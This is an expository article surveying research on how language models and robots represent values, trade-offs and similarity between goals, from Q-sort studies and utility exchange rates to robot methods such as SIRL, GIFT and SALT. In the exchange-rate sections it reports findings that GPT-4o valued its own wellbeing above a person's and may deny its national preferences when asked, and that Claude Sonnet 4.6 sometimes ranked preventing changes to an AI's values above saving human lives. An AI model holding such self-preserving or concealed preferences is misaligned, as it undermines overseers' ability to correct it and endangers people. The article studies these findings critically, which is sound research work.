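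The researchers looked for people who had sorted the statements alike and found three shared viewpoints, the largest of which included 22 of the 35 people. They worked out a typical sort for each viewpoint and used a statement's scores in the three sorts as its coordinates in a three-dimensional space. Two statements are close in this space if each viewpoint gives them similar priority. For example, the statement that a good society doesn't leave vulnerable people to suffer alone scored (0, 0, 4), and the statement that people with more resources should help those who are struggling scored (−1, −2, 4), so the straight-line distance between them is $\sqrt{1^2+2^2+0^2}\approx2.2$. The right of adults to refuse medical treatment scored (1, 4, 0) and is 5.7 from the first statement.

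The researchers named the viewpoints Empathic Protection, Civic Decency, and Liberty and Accountability, but the names fit poorly. In Liberty and Accountability, comforting friends and helping the vulnerable rank highest, and the statement that governments should not tightly control information has one of the lowest scores. The comparison with models doesn't depend on the names.

Zheng and colleagues built a similar space for each model and compared it with the human one using Procrustes comparison and the rank correlation of the distances. Both scores can run from −1 to 1. The table gives the range of scores for each family of three models across the two temperatures.

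| Family | Rank correlation | Procrustes score | Cases with no score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | −0.04 to 0.18 | 0.12 to 0.37 | 0 of 6 |
| GPT | 0.01 to 0.14 | 0.16 to 0.37 | 0 of 6 |
| Qwen | 0.02 to 0.12 | 0.14 to 0.24 | 4 of 6 |
| Gemini | −0.03 to 0.06 | 0.04 to 0.12 | 1 of 6 |

All of these scores are low, and newer models didn't reliably do better. GPT-3.5-Turbo beat the much more recent GPT-5.2 on both measures at both temperatures.

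However, it is hard to know how high a score to expect, because nobody measured how well a second group of 35 people would match the first. The researchers did find that leaving out any one person hardly changed the three viewpoints.

The scores also compare different kinds of variation, because the human space comes from differences between people and a model's space comes from differences between its repeated runs. If a model gives the same ranking every time, no structure can be estimated. This happened with two of the Qwen models at both temperatures and with Gemini 3 Flash Preview at the lower one. These five cases have no score, even though a model that always gives the same ranking would seem to have the clearest priorities. At the lower temperature, the three least consistent models also had the three highest Procrustes scores. A model may therefore appear more or less aligned with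 people partly because its answers are more or less random.

In a simpler check that avoids this problem, the researchers correlated each model's average sort with the human viewpoint it matched best. The median correlation was 0.14 and the highest was 0.33, so the models seem to have ranked the statements quite differently from people. But the ranking also depended heavily on the instructions. When the researchers reworded them for GPT-5.1, the correlation between its old and new average rankings was only 0.10 at the lower temperature and 0.30 at the higher. These figures are rough because the researchers ran each wording only three times, but rewording the instructions apparently changed GPT-5.1's ranking about as much as the models' rankings differed from people's.

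Zheng and colleagues also recalculated the rank correlation within separate regions of the moral space, such as self-enhancement (ambition and status) and conservation (security, rules and tradition). The same model could match people's structure in some regions and have correlations near zero or below in others, even if its overall score was comparatively good. This disagreement is easier to miss because 69 of the 140 statements belong to a single region, concerned mainly with fairness, tolerance and personal freedom, and only eight belong to self-enhancement. An assistant that agreed with people about fairness but reversed their priorities about ambition could score well overall and still suggest poor alternatives to someone who has just missed a promotion.

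### Schwartz's circle

The regions come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who arranges ten basic values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as tradition and conformity, are compatible, and values on opposite sides conflict. Self-enhancement lies opposite *self-transcendence*, which is concern for the welfare of others, and conservation lies opposite openness to change.

In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) found that language models can reproduce this circle closely. They told a model to imagine being someone who greatly values power, or tradition, or one of the other eight, and then gave it a standard 40-item questionnaire about values. Each item describes a fictional person, and the respondent rates how much that person is like them. The researchers combined many such runs into a simulated population, correlated the ten values across it, and placed them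 on a flat map so that strongly correlated values were close together. They then used Procrustes comparison to measure how well this map fit one made from human data. The seven models scored between 71 and 88, where 100 is a perfect fit.

In one large study, up to 53% of people had no single dominant value. Yehudai and colleagues made their population more realistic by using a model without any value prompt to represent these people. The average score improved somewhat, from 79 to 83.

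These scores are much better than those from the Q-sorts, but the two can't be compared directly because ten values on a flat map are easier to match than 140 statements in three dimensions. More importantly, the prompts specified what the models should value. The prompt for power mentioned social status, prestige and control over people, and the questionnaire then measured values from the same theory. The experiment shows that models have learned how values fit together in people, but not that a model's own priorities are arranged in the same way.

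An assistant could still use that knowledge to guess, for example, that a diner who cares about tradition would rather not try something unconventional. However, the circle shows which values the same people tend to hold, not which values could replace each other.

Models did less well on some links between values and behaviour. Yehudai and colleagues correlated each of ten values with various behaviours, in both the simulated populations and human studies, and measured how well the two patterns agreed. Agreement averaged 0.78 for a game in which players divide money between themselves and charity, and 0.73 for everyday behaviour. It was only 0.45 for people's choice of charitable causes and 0.39 for their general tendency to help and share. The choice of causes is probably the closest of these to choosing a substitute goal, because the causes compete for the same donation.

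### Training on one value and measuring the others

Another way to study how a model arranges values is to strengthen one and see which others change. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, did this with 66 values drawn from the constitution that the AI company Anthropic published to describe how its Claude models should behave. Several of these values directly concern goal substitution. One is to help with the user's chosen approach after voicing any concerns, instead of repeatedly pushing an alternative. Another is to infer the most plausible meaning of an ambiguous request.

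The researchers used four open models from the Olmo and Qwen families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They trained separate copies on 49 of the values in two ways. In *preference training*, a copy learned from 4,000 pairs of responses in which one response followed the value better. In *example training*, it learned to imitate 5,000 responses that followed the value. The researchers then tested every copy on scenarios in which two values called for different actions, such as telling a user an unwelcome truth or respecting a decision already made. Another language model scored how far each action followed each value. A value's adherence score, from 0 to 1, is the average over all scenarios involving that value.

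Let $a$ be the original model's adherence to value $v_2$, and $a'$ its adherence after training on value $v_1$. The generalization score is

$$G(v_1,v_2)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a'\ge a\\[2ex]\dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a'<a\end{cases}$$

The score is the share of the possible improvement in adherence that the training achieved. If adherence fell, the score is negative and its size is the share of the original adherence that the training removed.

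Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers train a model to give honest feedback on creative work and then measure its adherence to a second value, correcting bad advice. If that adherence rises from 0.60 to 0.70, the score is $0.10/0.40=0.25$. If it falls from 0.60 to 0.45, the score is $-0.15/0.60=-0.25$. A score of 1 would mean that the model always corrected bad advice after training, and a score of −1 would mean that it never did.

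Preference training often changed values it was not meant to change. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the training had an average score of 0.33 on the value it was meant to strengthen, while the other values changed by an average of 0.18 in either direction. Training an assistant to be more helpful when a request fails could therefore also change how readily it respects a user's refusal.

### Descriptions and activations

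Liu and colleagues wanted to predict these side effects without doing the training. They first tried the simplest method, which was to embed a short description of each value and calculate the cosine similarity of every pair. These similarities had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with the generalization scores, so two values with similar descriptions were hardly more likely to strengthen each other than two with different descriptions.

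A method that looks inside the model did much better. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called *activations*. The researchers turned these into a vector for each value as follows:

1. They instructed the model to follow the value, and collected up to 1,000 responses.
2. They instructed it to do the opposite, and collected another set of up to 1,000.
3. They filtered out incoherent responses and those that ignored the instructions.
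4. At each layer, they averaged the activations for each set and subtracted the second average from the first.
5. They kept the vector from one layer. In the smaller models, they chose the layer at which adding the vector to the model's activations did most to make it follow the value.

The subtraction removes whatever the two sets have in common, such as their topics. Suppose a layer has only two activations, which average (5, 3) for honest feedback and (3, 4) for flattery. The vector for honest feedback is then (2, −1). If the activations average (6, 2) for correcting bad advice and (5, 3) for going along with it, the vector for correcting bad advice is (1, −1). The cosine similarity of the two vectors is $3/\sqrt{5\times2}\approx0.95$, so this method would predict that training on one value strengthens the other.

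The best activation methods reached a correlation of 0.45 with the generalization scores. They use cosine similarity, which is symmetric, but training on honesty may affect tact differently from how training on tact affects honesty. This limits a symmetric measure to a correlation of about 0.89, which the researchers estimated by making each table of scores symmetric and correlating it with the original. The limit is not an estimate of how well people would do. It shows that the side effects of training were mostly similar in both directions, and that the activation vectors missed much of what a symmetric measure could have predicted.

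The vectors also helped predict how robust a model would be after training on several values at once. Liu and colleagues trained 64 copies of a Qwen model on different sets of six values. They then inserted a response that violated one of those values into a conversation, as if the model had written it, and checked whether the model returned to its trained behavior or kept violating the value. Models trained on sets of values with similar activation vectors were more likely to return to their trained behavior, with a correlation of 0.43. When similarity was measured from the descriptions instead, the correlation was 0.12, which was not statistically significant.

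### Agreement across models

Different models arranged the values in much the same way. Across the four models and two kinds of training, the similarity tables built from activation vectors had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with each other. The generalization scores had an average correlation of 0.76. Their correlation was 0.87 to 0.94 between two models trained in the same way, but only 0.58 to 0.69 between preference training and example training, even within a single model. How a developer teaches a value may therefore affect the side effects more than which model learns it.

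As with restaurant bookings, a high overall correlation could hide disagreement about the details. Liu and colleagues made similarity tables for 266 values that an earlier study had found in Claude's conversations with users. The tables from an Olmo model and a Qwen model had a correlation of 0.82. They then used each table to sort the values into groups, such as one for rigorous reasoning and another for supporting users' relationships and emotional growth. The two sets of groups had an agreement score of only 0.24, where 1 means identical groups and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. This score may exaggerate the disagreement, because values near the border of a group can easily switch groups, but it is still a reason not to treat the groups as fixed sets of interchangeable values.

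### What people would have said

Similarity between the models' activations predicts what happens in training (0.45), but similarity between the written descriptions does not (0.05). This doesn't show that models arrange values very differently from people, because no people rated how similar the values are. Instead, an embedding model compared the descriptions as a substitute for human judgment. Such models handle negation badly, and many of the 66 descriptions depend on small words such as "without" and "rather than".

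A person reading the descriptions might well predict the side effects better. Most people could guess that training a model to give honest feedback on a poem will also make it more willing to tell someone an uncomfortable truth, since both risk disappointing the user.

The same embedding model made substantially better predictions when the researchers gave it examples of responses that followed and violated each value, instead of a description. So at least part of the failure came from the descriptions, which leave out most of what following a value involves. People who read "avoiding unnecessary padding" can imagine a padded answer, and would probably use that when judging similarity. But the activation methods still did better than embeddings of the examples, and people might also miss some of what the activations capture. For example, two values could affect each other in training because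 the responses share a tone that has little to do with what the values mean.

An experiment could settle the matter with fairly little effort. The 66 values form 2,145 pairs, or 45,760 triplets for odd-one-out judgments, far fewer than people have already judged for the THINGS objects. Researchers could compare people's similarity judgments with the activation vectors to measure representational alignment directly, and check whether those judgments predict the generalization scores. If the judgments predicted the scores better than the embeddings do, developers could use them to anticipate side effects. If not, a developer's intuition about which values are close would be a poor guide to training.

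### Exchange rates in models

Substitution usually involves a trade-off, as when a guest waits ninety minutes to eat at Lucia. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) estimated how language models trade one good for another. They repeatedly showed a model two outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which one the model preferred. The model had to answer "A" or "B", and they asked each question in both orders in case it favoured one position.

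They then fitted a *utility* to each outcome, a number that is higher the more often a model prefers the outcome. The utility of outcome $x$ varies around an average $\mu_x$ with a standard deviation of $\sigma_x$, and the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

$$P(x\succ y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If the two averages are equal, the probability is 50%.

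To calculate an exchange rate, Mazeika and colleagues varied the quantity of each good and fitted the curve $U(N)=a\ln N+b$, in which every doubling of the quantity $N$ adds the same utility. The exchange rate is the ratio of the quantities at which two goods have equal utility. For GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading general-purpose model of 2024, about ten lives in the United States were worth one life in Japan. The blogger Arctotherium, who used a similar method in *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, notes that the original results put Nigerian lives at roughly 20 times the value of American ones. The researchers also found that GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. When asked directly, the model may deny preferring one country's people to another's.

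A moderate tendency can produce a large exchange rate, so these rates need not reflect deliberate policies. As an invented example, suppose the curves for lives in two countries both have $a=0.5$, the second curve is 1.15 higher, and every $\sigma$ is 1. One life in the second country is then worth $N$ lives in the first when $0.5\ln N=1.15$, which gives $N\approx10$. Yet in a choice between one life in each country, the model would pick the second country only 79% of the time. If that share fell to 66%, the exchange rate would drop to about 3.

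Critics objected to the question as well as the arithmetic. The question described the options as "observations about the state of the world", so choosing one rescue didn't clearly mean letting the other person die. GPT-4o showed much weaker preferences between nationalities when the question was reworded. The researchers later said that the rates came much closer to 1 when models reasoned before answering. A forced choice also means that a model can only rate two lives equally by choosing each about half the time.

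The models' choices still showed some order. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triplets formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A model can therefore have an orderly ranking even when its exchange rates are very uncertain.

### Rates that change with the task

A later study, *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026), also found that rankings were stable but rates were not. Five models compared 50 outcomes, including deaths prevented, sums of money, animals saved and AI systems avoiding shutdown. They made these comparisons while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also without a writing task. Each model could reason for a few hundred words before choosing.

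The overall ranking of the 50 outcomes barely changed between tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96. But 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks, and the order within a category could change a lot. For outcomes involving human lives in different regions, the correlation between one model's rankings in two tasks was as low as 0.42.

To measure exchange rates, Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero and divided one outcome's utility by another's. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate across the five tasks was 2.47 times the smallest. This figure was 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, and 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Exchange rates can become very large when the utility being divided by is close to zero, so the median is more informative than the extremes. These exchange rates compare utilities, unlike the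 ten-to-one figure for GPT-4o, which compared quantities.

One result from Claude Sonnet 4.6 is hard to dismiss as an artifact of the arithmetic, because it depends only on how the model ordered the outcomes. When writing a school essay, the model ranked preventing changes to an AI's own values or design above preventing one death in a given world region, for six of the seven regions. It did the same for two regions when writing the video script, and for none in the other three settings.

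An assistant's trade-offs should change with the purpose of a request, but switching from a school essay to a news article seems a poor reason to change the relative value of a human life. If everyday trade-offs vary in the same way, an assistant that can't book the requested restaurant at the requested time might change the time when booking through a calendar but change the restaurant when answering in a chat, even for the same person and dinner. Nobody has tested this, and everyday trade-offs such as place against time might be more stable than the ones in the study.

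### Comparing trade-offs with people's

Neither study measured real people's exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues compared a model with a simulated citizens' assembly, in which a language model played citizens with profiles based on US census data. Llama 3.1 8B's choices matched the simulated majority's 73% of the time before it was trained on the assembly's preferences, and 91% afterward. The result suggests that developers can change a model's trade-offs, but the right trade-offs would have to come from actual people.

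*UtilityBench* (2026), one of two other studies that included people, tests how well language models perform when some errors are more serious than others. For 1,500 of its examples, 25 people and a language model judged how serious the consequences of an error would be, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.71. Agreement improved as the researchers combined more judgments from the people or the model. This is encouraging for an assistant that has to decide whether a substitution, such as a different booking, is risky enough to ask about first, although the human ranking combines many people's judgments rather than one user's.

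*Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) gave people and models four options instead of two in moral dilemmas, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to classify the values behind each choice. With more options, both people and models who were asked to advise someone chose wisdom more often and respect less often, but the models' choice of freedom fell much more sharply than people's. In dilemmas about acting as an agent, both moved towards cooperation and adaptability, but people also chose freedom considerably more often.

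Vote-splitting may explain some of these shifts, as with Tversky's countries, but it alone wouldn't explain why people and models shifted by different amounts given the same options. An assistant that finds more alternatives to a failed request could therefore give less weight to letting the user decide than a person would.

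## Teaching a robot what people count as similar

Someone who asks a robot for coffee may want the cup kept well away from their laptop, in case of a spill. If the cup holds only an espresso, the same person may want it right next to the laptop, to leave the rest of the table clear. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) use this example in *SIRL* to argue that people's preferences change from day to day, while the features they care about, such as distance from the laptop, stay the same. In their method, Similarity-based Implicit Representation Learning, the robot first learns these features from people's similarity judgments and then learns each person's preferences.

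People judged the similarity of robot arm movements, which are ways of reaching a goal rather than goals themselves. The movements are still closer to goals than pictures of objects are, because keeping a laptop dry is part of what the person wants.

### Features first, preferences second

A robot that learns from people usually estimates a *reward function*, which scores every possible movement, and then makes the movement with the highest score. But a few demonstrations fit many reward functions. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) describes a person who guides a robot's arm so that a cup stays away from a laptop. The robot might conclude instead that the person likes the cup upright, or likes curved paths. The researchers had people first teach the feature "distance from the laptop" on its own, by starting the arm directly above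 the laptop and moving it steadily outwards. Each point on this path is farther from the laptop than the points before it, so a path with ten points gives the robot 45 pairwise comparisons. Once the robot has learned the feature, one demonstration may be enough.

Bobu and Peng (2022), in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, proposed this order, which they call "divide and conquer", as a general approach to robot learning. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, then reviewed more than 100 papers and gave the approach a mathematical aim. Let $\phi_H(s)$ be the numbers that represent a situation $s$ for the person, and $\phi_R(s)$ the numbers that represent it for the robot. In slightly simplified notation, their measure of alignment is

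$$\psi(\phi_R,\phi_H)=-\min_F\sum_s\lVert F^{\top}\phi_R(s)-\phi_H(s)\rVert^2-\lambda\dim(\phi_R)$$

The matrix $F$ translates the robot's numbers into the person's, and the sum measures the error that remains after the best translation. The last term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises the robot for using more numbers than it needs, because irrelevant ones make accidental patterns more likely. The paper offers no practical way to maximise $\psi$. It cites a comparison in which features that people taught one at a time had a third of the alignment error of raw observations, but this advantage disappeared when people taught the features badly.

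A robot could score perfectly on the sum and still pick the wrong substitute, because $F$ can rescale the robot's measurements. Suppose one alternative differs from the original movement by 1 unit of height and another by 2 units of laptop distance, so the person sees the first as nearer. If the robot records laptop distance at a tenth of its size, the second is only 0.2 units away and the robot treats it as nearer. $F$ can multiply laptop distance by ten and recover the person's numbers exactly, but a robot that picks its nearest alternative doesn't do this multiplication.

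### Which two movements are most alike?

People can teach a robot features one at a time only if they can say what the features are. SIRL removes this requirement by having people pick the odd one out of three movements at a time. A person might judge two movements similar even though they take very different routes, because both stay low and far from a laptop.

A neural network $\phi$ gives each movement an embedding, and the distance $d$ between two movements is the squared straight-line distance between their embeddings. For an anchor $A$, a matching movement $P$ and the odd one out $N$, the penalty is the *triplet loss*, a version of which Garcia and Isik later used to train video models, with the margin $\alpha$ set to 0.2:

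$$\mathcal{L}(A,P,N)=\max\{d(A,P)-d(A,N)+\alpha,\ 0\}$$

Either of the two matching movements could equally be the anchor, so Bobu and colleagues calculate the loss once with each and add the results.

In an invented example, the embedding has two dimensions and $\alpha=1$. The person matches movements $A$ and $B$, which avoid the laptop, and rejects $C$, which passes over it. The network currently places $A$ at (0, 0), $B$ at (2, 0) and $C$ at (1, 1). The matching pair is the farthest apart, with $d(A,B)=4$ and $d(A,C)=d(B,C)=2$, so the loss is $(4-2+1)+(4-2+1)=6$.

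Training moves each point in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Calculus gives these directions as (6, −2) for $A$, (−6, −2) for $B$ and (0, 4) for $C$. With a step of 0.05 times those amounts, the points become:

| Movement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ | (0, 0) | (0.3, −0.1) |
| $B$ | (2, 0) | (1.7, −0.1) |
| $C$ | (1, 1) | (1, 1.2) |

Now $d(A,B)=1.96$ and the other two distances are 2.18. The order is right, but the margin is too small, so a loss of 1.56 remains for the next step. In practice, training adjusts the network's weights instead of moving the points directly. This also shifts the points for other movements, which is how the robot generalises to movements that nobody has compared.

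### From similarity to preference

Next, the robot shows someone two movements and asks which they prefer. A second network, $R$, scores each movement from its position in the embedding. The model assumes that people usually choose the higher score but sometimes don't:

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{R(\phi(A))}}{e^{R(\phi(A))}+e^{R(\phi(B))}}$$

If the scores are 2 and 1, the person prefers $A$ with a probability of 0.73. Training adjusts $R$ to make the person's actual choices as probable as possible. Each person gets their own $R$, but everyone shares $\phi$, which stays fixed at this stage. The similarity questions therefore have to be answered only once, and different people can split them. Researchers still learn preferences on top of learned features. For example, *Improving through Interaction* (2026) does this using people's rankings of robot behaviours.

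### Simulated people

Bobu and colleagues first tested SIRL with simulated users in two settings. One was a five-by-five grid with a laptop and two obstacles. The other was a simulated arm with seven joints, where each movement consisted of 2,037 numbers. Four features mattered in each setting. For the arm, they were its height above the table, whether it held objects upright, and its distances from a laptop and a person.

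They compared SIRL with four other ways of getting an embedding:

- training a network to compress movements and reconstruct them, with no human input
- training on the preferences of 10 or 50 simulated users
- training on the preferences of one user who cared equally about all the features
- leaving the network's weights random

In both settings, with 1,000 similarity questions, SIRL's embeddings predicted the four features most accurately, and reward functions built on them best predicted the choices of 20 new simulated users. With only 100 questions, SIRL predicted preferences in the arm setting no better than chance.

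Surprisingly, the random embedding often beat the embeddings trained on preferences. The researchers suggest that preference training picks up features that correlate with the answers but don't cause them. If all the users in training dislike both laptops and the left side of the table, the network may not learn to tell the two apart. A random embedding has no such bias. The researchers let both kinds of embedding change while learning each new user's preferences, but starting with a biased embedding seems to have been worse than starting with a random one. Splitting the same number of questions among 50 users instead of 10 didn't solve the problem, because each user then answered very few.

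The simulations favoured SIRL in that the simulated users judged similarity by exactly the four features that determined their preferences, and gave all four equal weight. The results show that the method works when everyone judges similarity in the same way, but they can't show that real people do.

### Ten participants and two features

The real participants were ten people from a university campus, most with a technical background. The researchers reduced the features to two, height above the table and distance from the laptop, and described both to the participants. Each person answered 100 similarity questions, and the researchers combined all 1,000 answers into one shared embedding. They then assigned each person a preference with a reason, such as keeping the robot high above the table because there was smoke in the kitchen, and asked 100 questions about which movement better fitted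 that preference. They trained the robot on 70 of these answers and tested whether it could predict the other 30.

The shared embedding was twice as good as a random one at predicting the two features. It also led to better predictions of preferences in three tests:

| Test | Source of similarity answers | Source of preference answers | p-value | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | All ten participants | The same ten | 0.025 | 25% |
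| Held-out | Nine participants | The tenth | 0.043 | 21% |
| Simulated | All ten participants | Ten simulated users | below 0.001 | 47% |

The last column, calculated from the published test statistics, is the share of the variation in accuracy due to using SIRL instead of a random embedding. Real and held-out results were almost the same, so a new user may not need to answer any similarity questions. The better result with simulated preferences suggests that people's preference answers were quite noisy. Even so, the benefit for real people was much smaller than in the simulations.

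Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the interface showed three-dimensional movements on a flat screen, and that some participants judged similarity differently from different angles. More seriously, they say that by telling participants which features mattered, they had "almost 'engineered' their internal representation". This particularly weakens the held-out result, because nine people's answers would naturally fit a tenth person who had heard the same description, whether or not the ten would have agreed without it.

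Some participants also struggled when both features changed at once. Suppose that, of three movements, the second matches the first in height and the third matches it in distance from the laptop. To say which is more like the first, a participant has to decide whether height or laptop distance matters more, and that is a preference. SIRL's similarity questions were supposed to be independent of preferences, but here the answers depend on unstated weights, as Deshpande and colleagues' sum does.

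### Towards the laptop or away from it

Even a perfect shared embedding wouldn't show which alternatives a person would accept. Suppose the original path, which passes 30 cm from the laptop, is blocked. Two alternatives are identical except that one passes at 20 cm and the other at 40 cm. Both differ from the original by 10 cm, so neither is the closer substitute. Someone with a full cup would probably want the path at 40 cm, while someone trying to keep the table clear would want the one at 20 cm.

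SIRL's second stage can handle this. If each extra 10 cm adds 1 to the first person's score, the preference model gives a probability of 0.88 that they choose the wider path. If each extra 10 cm subtracts 1 from the second person's score, the probability is 0.12. The same similarity structure can therefore serve people with opposite preferences, as long as the robot also learns those preferences. A robot that chose an alternative goal using only SIRL's distances would have to guess whether the person loses anything by the change, although a short distance can limit how much they lose.

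But the second stage can't restore a distinction the embedding has lost. If the people who answered the similarity questions ignored the arm's speed, the embedding may put fast and slow versions of a path in the same place. The robot could then never learn that a nervous user prefers the slow one. An embedding for everyone would have to keep every distinction that matters to anyone. Bobu and Peng point out that it would then contain features irrelevant to the task at hand, and the robot could mistake one of these for the feature the person cares about.

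### Cold stoves and sharp knives

A feature can also matter only in some contexts. A robot arm should stay away from a hot stove, but when the stove is off, passing close to it is as good as passing far away. In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) argue that the person's priorities are the same in both cases and only the feature's importance changes. Their method adjusts each feature to its context before the robot learns any preferences. People compare two situations and say in which one the robot better respects a particular feature, such as distance from the stove. If the stove is off in both, they can answer that the two are equal. In tests with simulated users, robots that had learned these adjustments needed a tenth as many preference questions as the alternatives to reach the same accuracy.

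This keeps the idea of a shared structure but lets distances depend on the situation. The paper's study of 12 people casts doubt on whether the structure is shared. When participants taught a robot how far to keep a utensil from a person, depending on how sharp it was, six wanted roughly the same thing and the other six wanted five variations. For distance from a stove, seven agreed and five each had their own version. The researchers sorted the answers into groups afterwards, and some of the differences may be minor. Still, unlike SIRL's participants, these people were teaching their own preferences, and a structure based on the most common preference would have misrepresented about half of them.

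### Learning from what people look at

Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025), in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, object to similarity questions because answering them is tedious and doesn't help the person get the robot they want. In their study, 25 people designed signals for a small wheeled robot by browsing thousands of videos, sounds and head movements, without being told what to prefer. The researchers treated the options each person tried as similar to each other and different from the ones that person ignored, and trained an embedding with SIRL's loss. Choosing an option to try took about 9 seconds, compared with 27 seconds for answering a comparison question.

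They tested the embeddings on rankings by 42 other people. In 13 of 15 comparisons, a version of their method learned people's preferences fastest. This may be partly because it separates behaviours that are physically alike but mean different things. For example, head movements that express fear and excitement use very similar joint positions. On one measure, though, a random embedding tied for the best predictions about head movements, so the weak results for trained embeddings in SIRL's simulations were not unique to those two settings.

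This kind of data may be better than similarity judgments for learning which options are substitutes. Two options that someone considers for the same job are possible substitutes, even if they have little in common. But people also tried out behaviours unrelated to the signal they were designing, to see what the robot could do. An assistant that learned from a diner's browsing would have the same trouble telling the options the diner was seriously considering from those they looked at out of curiosity.

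### Language models instead of human answers

The most direct challenge to SIRL comes from a paper co-written by SIRL's lead author. In *GIFT*, Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026) argue that each intent has its own measure of similarity. For example, a paintbrush and modelling clay are equivalent when someone is packing art supplies, but the clay doesn't belong when they are setting aside painting supplies.

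GIFT infers which objects are similar from a user's demonstrations, without collecting similarity judgments from people. A language model compares the demonstrations with movements the user didn't choose and writes down the intent that best explains the difference. When a new object appears, the model assesses whether it would serve that intent. If it would, the robot treats it like the object in the demonstration. Otherwise, the robot ignores it. For example, a robot that has learned to pack a paintbrush can then pack clay without further training.

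Amin and colleagues tested this on four tasks with more than 50 new objects. GIFT predicted the preferred movement more accurately than methods based on the similarity of pictures or descriptions, which tended to confuse the paintbrush with a toothbrush. It also did better than the same language model without an inferred intent. It beat the next best method by 20% on packing a bag and filling a drawer, where several intents were possible, and by 7% on the two simpler tasks.

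This is good evidence that knowing the intent helps, but the researchers chose the intents and decided which objects fitted them, without asking users whether they would accept the clay. The language model also sometimes described an intent too broadly or too narrowly, and the system had no way to abstain when the intent was unclear. For example, someone who demonstrates packing a brush and a sketchbook might want art supplies in general, or only what they need for one watercolour class.

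*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a system that lets the person correct such mistakes in ordinary language. A language model edits the robot's list of features in three ways. After "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", it adds distance from the laptop, broadens this to all electronics, and removes an irrelevant feature about a bowl. In seven simulated navigation tasks, scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00. A system that could only add features scored as low as 0.59. When the language model rewrote the whole list at once, scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.99.

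Twelve people then corrected a simulated arm with FLEX and two simpler systems, and rated FLEX significantly better at understanding their intent, though the researchers had again told them which preferences to teach. FLEX also relies on the language model's common sense, which works for widely shared preferences but fails for personal or counterintuitive ones. Both GIFT and FLEX used GPT-4o, and newer models would probably infer common intents better. But even a better model couldn't know that one user keeps an old laptop in the kitchen because they don't mind spilling coffee on it, unless the user mentioned it or the robot asked.

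## A robot that proposes a safe alternative goal

SIRL taught robots which movements people find similar, but the goal stayed the same. In *Robots that Suggest Safe Alternatives*, Jeong, Chen and Bajcsy (2024) let the robot change the goal as well. They compare the robot to a friend who can't safely reach a mug on the top shelf and offers a cup from a lower one. Their method, SALT (Safe ALTernatives), first checks whether the robot can do what the person asked. If it can't, SALT proposes the most similar goal that the robot can achieve, and the robot goes ahead only if the person agrees.

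Jeong and colleagues also compared the robot's proposals with people's judgments. This seems to be the most direct test so far of whether a machine substitutes goals that people would accept, although it was small.

### The nearest goal the robot can achieve

Engineers often give a robot a *safety filter*. If the robot's next action would cause a collision, the filter replaces it with the closest safe action. SALT filters goals instead. Let $g_H$ be the goal the person requested, $\theta$ their intent and $s$ the robot's current situation. The robot proposes the goal

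$$g_R=\arg\min_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\ d\big(E(g),E(g_H);\theta\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V(s;g)\le 0$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of possible goals, $E$ turns a goal into a representation such as an embedding, and $d$ is the distance between two representations, given the intent. $V$ is the safety value, which is zero or negative if the robot should reach the goal without an accident. The robot discards every goal it expects to fail at and proposes the nearest one left. If the original request passes the check, the robot carries it out.

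When the possible goals are a few objects on a table, the robot can check each one, but a robot driving to a spot on the floor has infinitely many to choose from. SALT therefore draws 100 random spots around the requested one and keeps the nearest one that passes the check. If none pass, it searches more widely, and if that fails, it asks the person for a new goal.

The rule excludes unsafe goals, however similar they are to the original. The person's own conditions only affect the distance between goals, so the robot may still propose a goal that violates them. For example, someone microwaving soup can't use a metal bowl, but the robot will propose one if it is the only object it can lift.

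### The safety value

The robot already has a controller that learned to pursue goals by imitating human demonstrations. The safety value predicts how well that controller will do. A bowl may be within the arm's reach and still fail the check because the controller tends to fumble it.

Two measurements go into the value. The first, $l$, shows how far the robot is from success and is zero or negative once it succeeds. The second, $h$, becomes positive when something goes wrong, such as the gripper closing without the object in it. Over a whole attempt, the value is

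$$V=\min_{\tau}\ \max\Big\{l(\tau),\ \max_{\kappa\le\tau}h(\kappa)\Big\}$$

At each moment $\tau$, the robot takes the larger of two numbers, its current $l$ and the worst $h$ so far. $V$ is the lowest result over the attempt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot lifts a bowl twice and lets it slip during the second attempt:

| Moment | $l$ | $h$, clean lift | Larger number | $h$, bowl slips | Larger number |
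|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | −2 | 3 | −2 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The clean lift has a value of −1, so it passes. The second attempt has a value of 1 and fails, even though the bowl ends up at the right height, because the formula still counts the slip.

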